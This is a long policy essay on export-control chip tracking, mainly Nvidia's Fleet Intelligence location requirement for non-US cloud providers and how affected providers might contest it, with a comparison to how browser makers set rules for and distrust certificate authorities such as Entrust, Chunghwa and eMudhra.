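Supporters say that existing controls do not stop smuggling. *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, describes networks and front companies that continue to move American chips to forbidden buyers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Support is bipartisan. American Compass and two other conservative groups asked House leaders to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill, while the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said that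 "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Faisal reports.

Owners could also benefit, because Commerce's reports must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre operator that now needs a licence for every shipment might accept location checks in exchange for needing fewer licences. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to relax any controls, and Commerce might have no recommendations to make.

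The chip industry, including its American trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has opposed the bill. Several clauses address objections that a chip maker would naturally raise. Commerce must study whether enhancements would slow chips down or create new security flaws, it need not require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it can waive requirements that harm American competitiveness. The worry about competitiveness is serious, since a foreign buyer may prefer a slightly worse chip that doesn't report to Washington. An objection that tracking can't be done would be weaker. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

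Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill is too slow because some of its deadlines are longer than Rehman expects advanced AI to take to arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, was reading the version that the House committee passed in March, but the June amendment keeps that version's one-year deadline. The original bill had shorter deadlines, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them.

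The complaint about speed is fair, because chips can be exported without a security mechanism until the rule takes effect. But cutting the consultation would save little time. Commerce has 210 days for its first report and only 95 between the draft and the final rule. If Congress cut the first period to 120 days and kept the later intervals, the rule would arrive three months sooner and owners would have just as long to comment. Commerce could also start with audits, which need no new firmware, while it consulted on location checks. Rehman points out that the deadlines are maximums, so campaigners can press Commerce to beat them.

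Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence first. Random or very short-notice inspections would be harder to cheat. Commerce can still give fair warning of the rule by telling owners months ahead that inspectors may come and what they will look for, without revealing the date.

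## Nvidia's tracking requirement for cloud providers outside the United States

Congress has not yet made location checks compulsory, but Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia stated the requirement in one sentence of a press release dated 30 November 2026, which did not invite comments or describe any way to dispute a result.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also not said when providers must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers, or what happens to a provider that refuses. The clearest consequence reported so far is the loss of official partner status in Southeast Asia.

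### From optional to compulsory

When Nvidia presented the software in December 2025, it called the service "opt-in" and "optional". A data-centre company that bought chips that month could reasonably have expected never to have to send Nvidia any readings. The partner-status condition for Southeast Asia became public on 6 November 2026, and the wider requirement followed 24 days later.

Nvidia has been more consistent in opposing remote shutdown of its chips. In August 2025 it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In line with that position, Nvidia could not use its Fleet Intelligence software to disable chips it found in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking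 for AI GPUs* points out. A provider in a dispute with Nvidia can therefore keep its machines running, so it is much better off than an owner whose operating licence has lapsed.

It is unclear whether the requirement covers chips that Nvidia has already sold. Nvidia addressed it to providers rather than to particular chips, which suggests that providers would have to enrol the machines they already own. But Voltgrid News describes it as a condition of buying, in which case a provider that never ordered from Nvidia again could perhaps ignore it.

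The software supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It does not support the A100, an earlier chip that many providers still rent out, so a provider cannot enrol its A100s.

### What the software collects

Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program on each server that sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) lists what the agent monitors:

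- the chips' power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory, errors and how busy they are;
- the server's processor, memory, disk and network use;
- the drivers, high-speed network and software containers on it.

Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines and can't change their settings. The agent's code is open source, and a provider can save a sample of the output to its own disk to check what the agent would send out. These protections address much of the worry about a hidden backdoor.

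The readings could still be commercially sensitive, because they show when a cluster is busy and roughly how large a job it is running. Nvidia also runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so a provider may be sending this information to a competitor. Nvidia has not said whether it will share any of the data with BIS outside of audits.

The software also checks each chip's identity through attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so an owner of H100s can report which chips it has but can't prove it in the same way.

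It is harder to find out how the software establishes location. Its dashboard groups servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones". This grouping alone might show only where the provider said the machines were. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses communication delays. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a Reuters report that the software can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia should publish the method, because a provider can't properly contest a reading without knowing how the software produced it.

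### How signal delay limits a chip's location

A signal-delay check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. For each millisecond of delay, the chip can be at most 150 km away. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than a certain distance. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within the maximum distance from each one.

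A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because signals travel about a third slower in glass fibre than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and every router on the way adds a little time. A fifth of a millisecond of extra delay adds 30 km to the possible distance.

Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed such methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times article that Voltgrid News relays. That is enough to tell Oslo from Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper, similarly concludes that the technique is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

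Tracking a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it remotely. A Norwegian provider could pass every location check while renting its whole cluster to a Chinese company without the licence BIS now requires. The tracking requirement therefore does little to enforce the remote-access rule, although Nvidia announced the two compliance efforts together.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five kinds of method that CSET reviewed, only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. Inventory software was not secure enough. If Fleet Intelligence relies mainly on what providers enter when they enrol, it may belong in the same category as inventory software.

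The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. This is a strong argument for using the cheaper signal-delay checks first. But Feldgoise describes the results of these checks as leads for investigators and recommends following up with physical inspections.

A rare error can still produce a lot of false leads. Suppose Nvidia monitors 100,000 chips, of which 50 have really moved to a forbidden country, and the check catches 40 of these. If it also wrongly flags one honest chip in 1,000, it will flag about 100 of them. About seven in ten flags would then be wrong. The real proportion could be higher, because a smuggler has every reason to leave the agent off stolen chips, so the chips that Nvidia can see belong disproportionately to companies that cooperate. (These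 error rates are invented, and Nvidia has not published its own.)

### An honest provider fails a check

Suppose a Malaysian company rents out 2,000 Blackwell chips in Johor, about 30 km from a trusted server in Singapore. The chips normally reply to the server within 1 millisecond, which proves that they are within 150 km of it. Then a builder cuts a cable, traffic takes a long detour, and the replies take 20 milliseconds. Based on that delay, the chips could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The system marks all 2,000 as unconfirmed, and Nvidia puts the company's order for 1,000 more chips on hold.

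A provider first has to find out that its chips failed a location check, or that Nvidia has held an order for that reason. It can choose to receive alerts about errors and failures, but Nvidia has not promised to notify it in either case. The provider might hear only that the delivery is late.

Once the provider knows about the problem, it has good evidence to offer. Nvidia provides a tool that lets customers retrieve their own inventory reports, event logs and the health history of each server. If the records show that all 2,000 chips were working for a customer throughout Monday, nobody can have moved them to Guangzhou that day. The network operator can confirm that the cable was cut. After the repair, a reply within 1 millisecond would prove that the chips are in or near Johor, though Nvidia might still ask where they were during the outage.

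A provider's next difficulty is finding someone who can decide its case. A company that bought directly from Nvidia can write to its sales contact, but one that bought through a reseller may have to ask the reseller to pass on its evidence. Nvidia is creating the post of chief compliance officer, and on 17 November it set up a board committee to oversee its national-security policies and export compliance. It has not said that either will hear complaints from providers.

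The cloud provider could also ask Nvidia to inspect its site. Nvidia already visits customers' sites to check that products are where they should be, and an inspector could count the chips in a day. But Nvidia decides whether and when to visit, and the order stays on hold until it does.

The company in Johor could not yet appeal to the Under Secretary, because BIS would have made no decision. If BIS later saw the failed check in an audit and relied on it to refuse a licence, the licence applicant would get a notice of intent to deny. That notice might come months after the cable was cut, and it might go to a supplier rather than the company.

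A cloud provider might have a claim for damages if Nvidia or a reseller had made a binding promise to deliver by a certain date, unless the contract excused delays for export compliance. If the order was still only a request, the provider would probably have no claim.

Nvidia could prevent most of this with a short published procedure. It could repeat a failed check from two other servers, send the provider the readings the same day, and allow ten working days for a reply or a site visit. Someone outside the team that flagged the provider could then decide the case. A smuggler might use the ten days to hide evidence, but Nvidia could prevent it from getting more chips by holding new shipments in the meantime.

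### Why public-law duties do not bind Nvidia

The Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional right to due process bind only the government. The usual reason for exempting private companies is that they can't compel anyone. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and the seller should be equally free to choose its customers.

This holds even when the customer has no other supplier. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a privately owned electricity company cut off a Pennsylvania woman's power, and she argued that due process entitled her to notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled that due process did not apply because the company's decision was private, even though the company was heavily regulated and may have had a monopoly. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia would find it very hard to overcome this precedent.

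Contract law offers more protection, because a seller normally can't add a condition to a completed sale unless the buyer agreed to allow it. If the Norwegian company bought its chips outright in 2025, Nvidia probably can't make the monitoring software a condition of keeping them. But it can require the software for the next order, for partner status or perhaps for a new support agreement, and a provider that wants to grow needs at least one of these.

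Providers could ask for better contract terms before they buy, such as 60 days' notice of new monitoring duties, access to the evidence behind any flag, and an independent arbitrator. The largest buyers may be able to negotiate these terms, but small ones will usually have to accept the standard contract.

EU competition law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, which can include imposing unfair terms or treating equivalent customers differently (Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). A European neocloud could argue that its American rivals do not have to install the software. Nvidia would answer that chips outside the United States carry a greater risk of diversion and that it is helping customers comply with American law. That seems a fairly strong defense of the requirement itself, but a weaker defense of refusing to look at evidence that a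 flag was wrong. American competition law is less helpful, because it generally lets even large companies decide whom to deal with. A case in either place could take years.

Reputation might matter more if buyers had good alternatives. Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps his customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it." Nvidia risks few sales by requiring that promise, while appearing lax could seriously damage its standing in Washington.

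Nvidia can also cut off a provider's supply, which is a stronger sanction than loss of partner status. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) says that AFP relayed a report in late November that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the report is right, a provider in those countries could lose its supply without failing any check.

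### Cloud customers' contracts

A start-up in Kuala Lumpur might be relying on the Johor company to supply 500 of the 1,000 chips that Nvidia has put on hold. The start-up has no contract with Nvidia and no access to the readings. Its only claim is against the Johor company, which has done nothing wrong.

Judging by the standard terms of the largest cloud companies, a customer can expect little. Amazon and Google are American, so Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to them, but smaller providers often use similar terms.

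| | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a major function | 12 months' notice, with exceptions for security, legal requirements and undue burden | 12 months' notice for significant changes, with exceptions |
| Suspending a customer | Immediately on notice, for example if the customer's use could expose Amazon or others to liability | After 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy, or immediately if Google reasonably believes the law requires it |
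| Reasons | Amazon must give notice of the suspension | On request, Google explains the basis for an emergency suspension unless the law forbids it |

Amazon's agreement also has a clause that closely fits the situation a chip rule could create. Amazon can end the contract immediately if a supplier of technology behind the service ends its relationship with Amazon or requires Amazon to change how it provides that technology. Amazon can also do so to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which appears to include requests without legal force.

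These clauses make sense for the provider, which shouldn't owe damages for obeying the law or for a supplier's decision it couldn't prevent. But each company in the chain can pass the loss on until it reaches the final customer. Neither set of terms gives the customer an independent appeal. A customer with a large training run should therefore negotiate for what it most needs, such as a week to save and move its work and a refund of prepaid fees.

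### European rules for online platforms

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires some private companies to explain themselves to the businesses that depend on them. It covers search engines and services through which businesses reach consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores.

A marketplace covered by the regulation must normally give businesses at least 15 days' notice of changes to its terms, or longer if they need more time to adapt. If it suspends a seller, it must give its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the suspension takes effect. If it ends its whole service to a seller, it must normally give reasons 30 days in advance. All but small marketplaces must also run a free internal complaints system and name mediators.

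In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, which it considered largely superseded by newer laws. Some provisions that other EU laws refer to would remain in force for a transitional period. The regulation stays in force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a repeal and it takes effect.

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires companies that host information for others to state their reasons clearly and specifically when they remove content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Under Article 20, a user of an online platform has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days,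 but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt small companies.

The EU wrote neither law for chip vendors. Nvidia doesn't connect the Johor company with consumers by selling it chips, and a location check has nothing to do with illegal content. The laws fit cloud companies slightly better, because Article 17 covers hosting services, including cloud storage. A cloud customer in Paris could ask for reasons if its provider suspended its account over what it had stored there. It probably couldn't use Article 17 if the provider cut it off because of where the customer's parent company is based.

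The rules are still a useful model because they show that a private company can give very many users notice, reasons and a way to complain. Nvidia has far fewer neocloud customers than a marketplace has sellers, and each may have millions of dollars at stake, so individual explanations should be affordable. The rules would need one change for chips, because neither law generally suspends a platform's decision during a complaint, and a provider waiting for a shipment may need an answer within days.

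### Vendors acting under government pressure

Nvidia announced the requirement the day before its chief executive was due to appear before Congress. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the changes were a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website had already said that smuggling prosecutions raised serious questions about Nvidia's compliance. Nvidia describes the tracking tool as a way to prepare for BIS audits. No public order required these changes, so they are formally a private decision.

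The argument for treating such a decision as the government's is that officials could otherwise avoid every procedural duty by speaking to Nvidia informally. BIS must give the applicant reasons and an appeal if it refuses the Johor company a licence, but if an official tells Nvidia that it would be wise to stop supplying the company, the company loses the same chips and nobody has to give it either.

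American courts have sometimes accepted this argument. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules permitted, but did not require, private railways to test workers for drugs after certain accidents and rule violations. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches, partly because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted to share the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable. A tool that produces records for BIS audits is somewhat similar, and would be more so if Congress passed a tracking law and Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply.

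The opposite view is that companies routinely respond to political pressure and usually have their own reasons for doing so. Nvidia wants to avoid prosecution, keep its access to foreign markets and head off stricter laws. If every cautious decision made Nvidia legally part of the government, each customer it turned away might sue, and it would have good reason to stop taking voluntary precautions against smuggling. Courts would also have to determine how much of a decision came from an official's hint and how much from the company's own lawyers.

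The Supreme Court usually asks whether the government coerced a company or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. A threat to block Nvidia's export licences unless it dropped a particular provider might well meet that test, but awkward questions at a hearing are unlikely to. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that a state official may not coerce insurers and banks into cutting ties with a group to punish its speech. The group was suing the official rather than the companies, which seems a better approach for chips too, since it leaves the vendor free to act on its own judgement. But it would help few foreign providers, because those without property or a presence in the United States probably have no constitutional claim.

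Congress or BIS could deal with the clearest cases without waiting for the courts. They could leave a general requirement like Fleet Intelligence to Nvidia, but require any official who wanted a vendor to cut off a named provider to ask in writing and give reasons. BIS would treat the request as its own decision. The provider would get a copy unless BIS could show that disclosure would help the provider hide chips, and it could then appeal to the Under Secretary as if it had been refused a licence.

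## Certificate authorities: how browser makers change the rules and withdraw trust

Since the 1990s, browser makers have set conditions for businesses that can't easily do without them, as Nvidia now does.

A web browser has to check that a page claiming to be from a bank really comes from the bank. A certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the bank controls its web address and signs a certificate linking the address to the bank's public key. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature can be traced back to a root, one of the issuer's master keys, on a list of roots the browser trusts. Each large browser maker runs a root programme, which is made up of such a list and the rules for staying on it. Google can remove an issuer's roots from Chrome's list without permission from a court or regulator. People who use Chrome to visit the websites of that issuer's customers then see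 a full-page warning instead. Chrome accounts for about 65% of browser use, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025), so very few websites would keep buying from that issuer.

### How the CA/Browser Forum votes

Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, called the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum and change them by ballot. The Forum is a voluntary group with no corporate status and, under its *Bylaws*, no regulatory power over its members or anyone else.

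1. A representative of any voting member proposes a ballot, and representatives of two other voting members endorse it.
2. Members discuss it for at least seven days. A new version restarts the seven days, and the ballot fails if 90 days pass after the latest version without a vote.
3. Members vote by public email for exactly seven days.
4. The ballot passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers, and half plus one of those cast by browser makers and other companies whose software checks certificates. Abstentions don't count towards either share, but more than half of the usually active members must take part.
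5. Members then have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents that the new rule would affect.

If 25 issuers and four browser makers vote yes or no, either nine issuers or two browser makers can block a ballot. Neither group can impose a rule on the other through the forum.

Website owners have no vote. They can become "interested parties" by signing the forum's patent agreement, which lets them post to the public mailing list and join working groups. The voting members can remove them at their own discretion. Everyone else can read the list and send questions.

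Under the minimum periods, members could adopt a rule two weeks after someone proposed it, and it could become final about a month later. A shop owner who buys one certificate a year would almost certainly miss the discussion. But members have taken much longer over large changes.

### Ballot SC-081v3

In April 2025 the forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the ballot, and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. Wilson had revised a draft in response to comments the previous December (Wilson 2024, *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*). Formal discussion lasted from 28 January to 1 April.

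Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, none voted against it and five abstained (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. Nobody declared a conflicting patent, and the change became part of the rules on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). In *Preparing for 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificates*, the issuer SSL.com tells customers what to expect at each stage.

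| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | How long an issuer can rely on one check of who controls the web address |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Issuers and website owners therefore had 11 months between the vote and the first reduction, and almost four years before the last. The ballot's stated reason for this pace is that nobody could predict every effect of the change. Members can see the effects of the 200-day limit before it falls to 100 days, and can vote to alter the later stages.

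The ballot also gives detailed reasons for shorter lifetimes. A certificate records facts that were true when the issuer checked them but may stop being true. For example, someone who sells a web address may still hold a valid certificate for it and could use that certificate to impersonate the new owner. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but browsers don't reliably detect revocations. They do reliably enforce expiry dates. Shorter lifetimes would also make it quicker to replace a type of cryptography if researchers found a weakness in it.

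Most of the extra work falls on website owners. A company with 1,000 certificates had to make about 920 replacements a year under the old limit, and will have to make about 7,800 a year from 2029. Software that renews certificates automatically can manage this, but doing it by hand would be close to impossible. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it worried that websites unable to automate would give up encryption altogether.

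### What a browser maker can do without a vote

The issuers' support for SC-081v3 may partly reflect what happened after they rejected a similar proposal in 2019. That proposal, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC22*, would have cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. In an email discussion of the ballot, one participant was already considering what root programmes might require "should the ballot fail". It failed because most issuers voted against it. Five months later, Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla did the same.

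An issuer voting in 2025 therefore knew that a no vote might achieve nothing. It could still use the forum to obtain, for example, a slower timetable or a correction to a technical mistake. Browser makers also benefit from the forum, because issuers know much more about their customers' systems than browser makers do. But the two-thirds majority rule protects issuers only as long as browser makers choose to respect it.

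Google sometimes gives early warning of its plans. In a presentation to the forum in March 2025, Chrome Security (2025) invited feedback on a non-binding list of long-term aims called "Moving Forward, Together". It also said it had contacted several issuers whose roots it intended to remove because nobody was using them.

Google's rules for Chrome can affect people who are not using a browser. One rule ends the use of ordinary website certificates to identify computers connecting to a server. Some business equipment depended on this, including Cisco's Expressway, which connects remote staff to their company's phone and video system. A company could therefore have trouble with its phones because of a Chrome policy it had no reason to read. Cisco's *為公共CA證書中的客戶端身份驗證EKU日落準備Expressway* tells customers to check their certificates, offers temporary workarounds until June 2026 and describes two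 software releases that deal with the problem.

Google's most recent rule gives website owners much less time than SC-081v3 did. On 3 December 2026, it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting issuers' keys of a type called P-256 on 15 March 2027, 102 days later. The change is part of a move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Google cites "increased urgency" but says little about why the deadline is March. Website owners must replace any certificate that depends on such a key by then, even if the certificate is valid for months longer. Google says it has told all the affected issuers, but website owners have to check their own certificates.

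### Entrust

When an issuer breaks the rules, it has to report the incident publicly on Bugzilla, the bug-tracking site run by Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Staff of the root programmes, other issuers and members of the public can then question it, sometimes pointedly. In a 2025 thread on the site about certificates for Taiwanese government websites, someone asked the issuer why it had used an out-of-date report form. The issuer admitted in its report that it had not thoroughly checked the records in which owners of web addresses name the issuers they allow.

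By 2024 Entrust, an American issuer, had a long record of such incidents. On 27 June Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, which Dickson (2024) posted to a public mailing list for Google's root programme, gave detailed reasons. It listed nine kinds of failure, citing particular incidents for each. The failures included breaking rules deliberately, reporting incidents late and not keeping promises to improve.

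Entrust could answer these criticisms before Google decided. It submitted a report on how it would improve and, after criticism, a second one. Google judged the second report only superficially better and found that some of what Entrust did in continuing incidents contradicted it. Nvidia had much less chance to respond in April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China.

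Dickson called the decision "firm" and offered no appeal. Entrust might regain Chrome's trust if it showed "genuine change", but Google gave no date or test for this.

Google first planned to reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October 2024, then moved the cutoff to 12 November, 138 days after the announcement, to match a Chrome release. Certificates issued before the cutoff would work until they expired. A website that got a 398-day certificate from Entrust on 11 November could use it until mid-December 2025, so its owner had almost 18 months from the announcement to find another issuer. This grace period will shrink under SC-081v3. If Google makes a similar decision in 2030, the last certificates will expire 47 days after they are issued.

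Google also provided a way to simulate the change so that website owners could test their sites before November. It let companies override the decision on their own computers by installing Entrust's root certificate, so their internal websites could keep using Entrust certificates.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) responded for Entrust that the company was disappointed, but added, "We understand what led us here." According to the reseller SSL2BUY, Entrust gave up being a root issuer and arranged to supply certificates through SSL.com. In January 2025, Sectigo announced that it was buying Entrust's public certificate business.

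### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, ran the issuer that supplied certificates to government websites. The Taiwanese transport ministry owns 35.29% of the company. DIGITIMES reported that a configuration mistake in 2024 affected more than 6,450 of these certificates, many of which belonged to government agencies, and that the issuer did not revoke them all within the five days the forum's rules allowed.

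On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa and from Netlock, a Hungarian issuer, on 1 August. Google gave 63 days' notice, less than half of what Entrust's customers had. As with Entrust, existing certificates would work until they expired, and companies could overrule the decision on their own machines.

Google explained much less this time. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2025) refers to "compliance failures", unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress, without naming any incident. It gives the same reasons for both companies, so readers can't tell which complaint applies to which company. The Chrome Root Program's public notice, *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), is equally general and doesn't describe how either company might regain Chrome's trust.

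Chunghwa disputed the decision. It told Focus Taiwan that it had been late in adjusting some procedures to Chrome's new policy but now complied fully, and that no keys had leaked. A Taiwanese official agreed that there were "no security concerns" and blamed poor management and procedures. Blaming procedures weakens this defence, because browsers rely on an issuer's procedures for checking who controls a website. But if Chunghwa really had fixed the problem, Google should have explained in its announcement why that was not enough, and it did not.

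Chunghwa's customers coped well. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had begun adding backup certificates from other issuers to government websites in March, two months before the announcement. Its *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism* says the ministry had "received relevant intelligence in advance". Chunghwa's chairman apologised in June and said the company would stop issuing certificates on 1 August, TVBS reported. *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26* (Jing and Chen, 2025) reports that by 25 July the company had reissued certificates, valid for up to a year, to every customer that agreed to an update. Chunghwa was therefore using the exemption for existing certificates to give its customers more time.

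An informal appeal to a different browser maker had worked earlier that year. Firefox was due to stop trusting an older Chunghwa root on 15 April 2025, but Chunghwa and the ministry persuaded Mozilla that keeping to this date would disrupt many government services, DIGITIMES reported. It is good that Mozilla listened, but an issuer serving only a few hundred small shops could hardly have made the same argument.

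The Control Yuan, Taiwan's state oversight body, also investigated how far the damage reached and whether the digital ministry and the issuer had done their jobs (*調查報告*). It could criticise both but could not overturn Google's decision.

### An emergency at eMudhra

On 17 October 2026 a security researcher told Google that eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had generated eight of its signing keys with far too little randomness. Anyone could work out the private keys and use them to impersonate any website, as Google explained in *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Google blocked the keys remotely, without users having to update or restart Chrome. Giving notice first would have been dangerous, because it would have told criminals which keys to use and how long they had.

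eMudhra says it revoked the affected keys within 14 hours and had issued no website certificates with them, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Five days after the researcher's report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the business, which brought in only about 1% of its revenue. Its shares fell 20% that day, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026). Its first estimate was that about 30,000 certificates would need to move, EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reported.

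Google then had to decide whether to keep trusting eMudhra's other root, which had no known weak keys. In early November, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2026) said that eMudhra had not answered questions about its key handling well enough to rule out further danger. Chrome would reject certificates issued under this root after 16 November.

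The incident report that eMudhra filed on 10 November supports Google's caution. In it, eMudhra disclosed that eight more keys, created on the same day as the weak ones, had passed through the memory of an ordinary program outside the secure hardware meant to hold them. eMudhra could not prove that it had handled these keys properly and had revoked them on 7 November, according to *eMudhra 憑證事件的事故報告、macOS 修正版與 G1 根的期限* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The incident report gave no evidence that anyone had obtained the keys. Mozilla adopted Google's cut-off date, and Microsoft scheduled its removal of the root for the same day.

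| Google's decision | Notice before Chrome acted | Certificates issued before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust, 2024 | 138 days | Work until they expire |
| Chunghwa and Netlock, 2025 | 63 days | Work until they expire |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | None | Blocked |
| eMudhra's other root, 2026 | Less than two weeks | Work until they expire |
| All issuers' P-256 keys, 2026 | 102 days | Owners must replace them by the deadline |

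### Public evidence but no appeal

Anyone can read the incident reports and the replies to them, so an issuer has a fair idea of the case against it long before a browser maker acts, and outsiders can check the accusations. A company that BIS puts on the Entity List has nothing comparable. Public discussion also makes it harder for a browser maker to invent a reason for withdrawing trust, since other issuers would notice if it punished one of them for something it tolerated in the rest.

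The decisions themselves are less open to challenge. Google's root programme writes Chrome's policy, judges whether an issuer has met it and decides the penalty. An issuer that disagrees can write to the same people. Google also runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it can remove a competitor from the market. There is no sign that it acted against Entrust for that purpose, and Mozilla reached a similar decision on Entrust a month later. The Chunghwa decision is harder to check against those of other browser makers. Safari and Edge still accepted Chunghwa's new certificates at the time, which could mean that Google was too strict or that the others were slow.

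Browser makers have a strong argument against anything resembling a stay. A single untrustworthy issuer can endanger every website, including those that have never dealt with it, because browsers accept its certificates for any address. If Google had to keep trusting an issuer while a court spent two years considering the case, all of Chrome's users would bear the risk.

However, an independent review wouldn't have to suspend anything. Google waited 138 days before blocking Entrust's new certificates. A small panel of auditors and people from other root programmes could have read Entrust's two reports and published an opinion within 60 days, and Google would still have had time to change its mind before November. For Chunghwa, a panel would have needed to work faster, or Google could have given another month's notice. In an emergency like eMudhra's, the panel could start work after the block.

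Website owners are in a worse position than issuers, since they have usually done nothing wrong and had no part in the discussion. They get instructions and time to move. Except in the cases of the weak eMudhra keys and the P-256 rule, they can also keep using certificates they have already bought. Some still want a say, and in 2024 one DigiCert customer went to court to stop DigiCert from meeting a revocation deadline.

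### The European Union's Article 45

The EU has limited what browser makers can do to some issuers. Its eIDAS Regulation, a law on electronic identity, provides for "qualified" website certificates, which state who is behind a website and come from issuers supervised by a national authority. Article 45, as revised in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise these certificates and display their identity information, with a temporary exception for small new companies.

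Article 45a bars browser makers from taking measures that conflict with this duty unless they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. A browser maker that takes such measures must write to the European Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's holder, describing its concerns and what it has done. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should keep its qualified status, asks the browser maker to end the measures.

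This would provide much of what Chunghwa lacked. The issuer would get specific reasons, the website owner would get direct notice, and someone other than the browser maker would review the evidence. The browser maker could keep its precautions in place in the meantime, so users would not have to wait for protection.

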